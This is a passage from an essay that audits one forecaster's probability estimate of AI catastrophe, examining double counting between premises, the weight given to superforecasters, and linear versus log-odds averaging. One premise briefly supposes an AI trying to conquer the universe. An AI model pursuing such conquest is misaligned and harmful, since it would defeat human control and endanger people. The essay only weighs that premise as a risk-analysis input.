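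With the old factors, the new claims would have given 3.8%, a rise of 0.4 points. With the new average, the old claims would have given 15.5%, which is 1.9 points below the new estimate. Either way, the year's evidence about the claims explains less than a seventh of the total rise. The rest comes from corrections to the method, though the evidence also influenced some of those corrections.

### Where the premises and adjustments overlap

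Shapira warned in the debate that Robins's claims were not independent and that nobody could rigorously multiply them. An AI that becomes morally good as it becomes intelligent presumably won't try to conquer the universe. If the 25% for the second claim already includes the 15% for the first, Robins has counted the same possibility twice, and the estimate should be 19.1%. Shapira also thought that alignment appeared in two places. Robins answered that one claim was about AI being aligned without special effort and the other was about what people could achieve by trying. That distinction is fair if the figure for what people could achieve assumes that AI won't be aligned without special effort.

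The arrival date is also linked to the claims about safety. Robins raised the chance of AGI by 2040 from 85% to 95% but left the chance of aligning a superintelligence at 20%. If having less time lowers that chance to 15%, the estimate rises to 18.0%. Ignoring this link between premises is the opposite mistake to double counting.

Fast progress also affected the calculation by lowering Robins's trust in the superforecasters. Their miss on the mathematical Olympiad was one reason he cut their weight from what he describes as 80% to 60%. That cut alone raised the result from 9.1% to 17.4%, while the new arrival date added less than two percentage points. But the superforecasters made the 0.88% forecast in 2026, when they already knew about the Olympiad, and it was higher than their earlier ones. Lowering their weight for the old error is therefore partly double counting, unless they have corrected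 it too little. Their forecast also covered a narrower outcome, the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and a future without peace need not kill that many.

The choice of average matters even more than the weight. Robins says he could have combined the two figures logarithmically. Averaging the log-odds with the same 60% and 40% weights would have given 4.9% instead of 17.42%, because it gives much more influence to a figure close to zero than an ordinary average does. He calls his weight largely arbitrary and says he has wide error bars in both directions, so the two decimal places in 17.42% come from the arithmetic and don't indicate precision. Changing the weight and the type of average is a better first test of the estimate than arguing about the claims.
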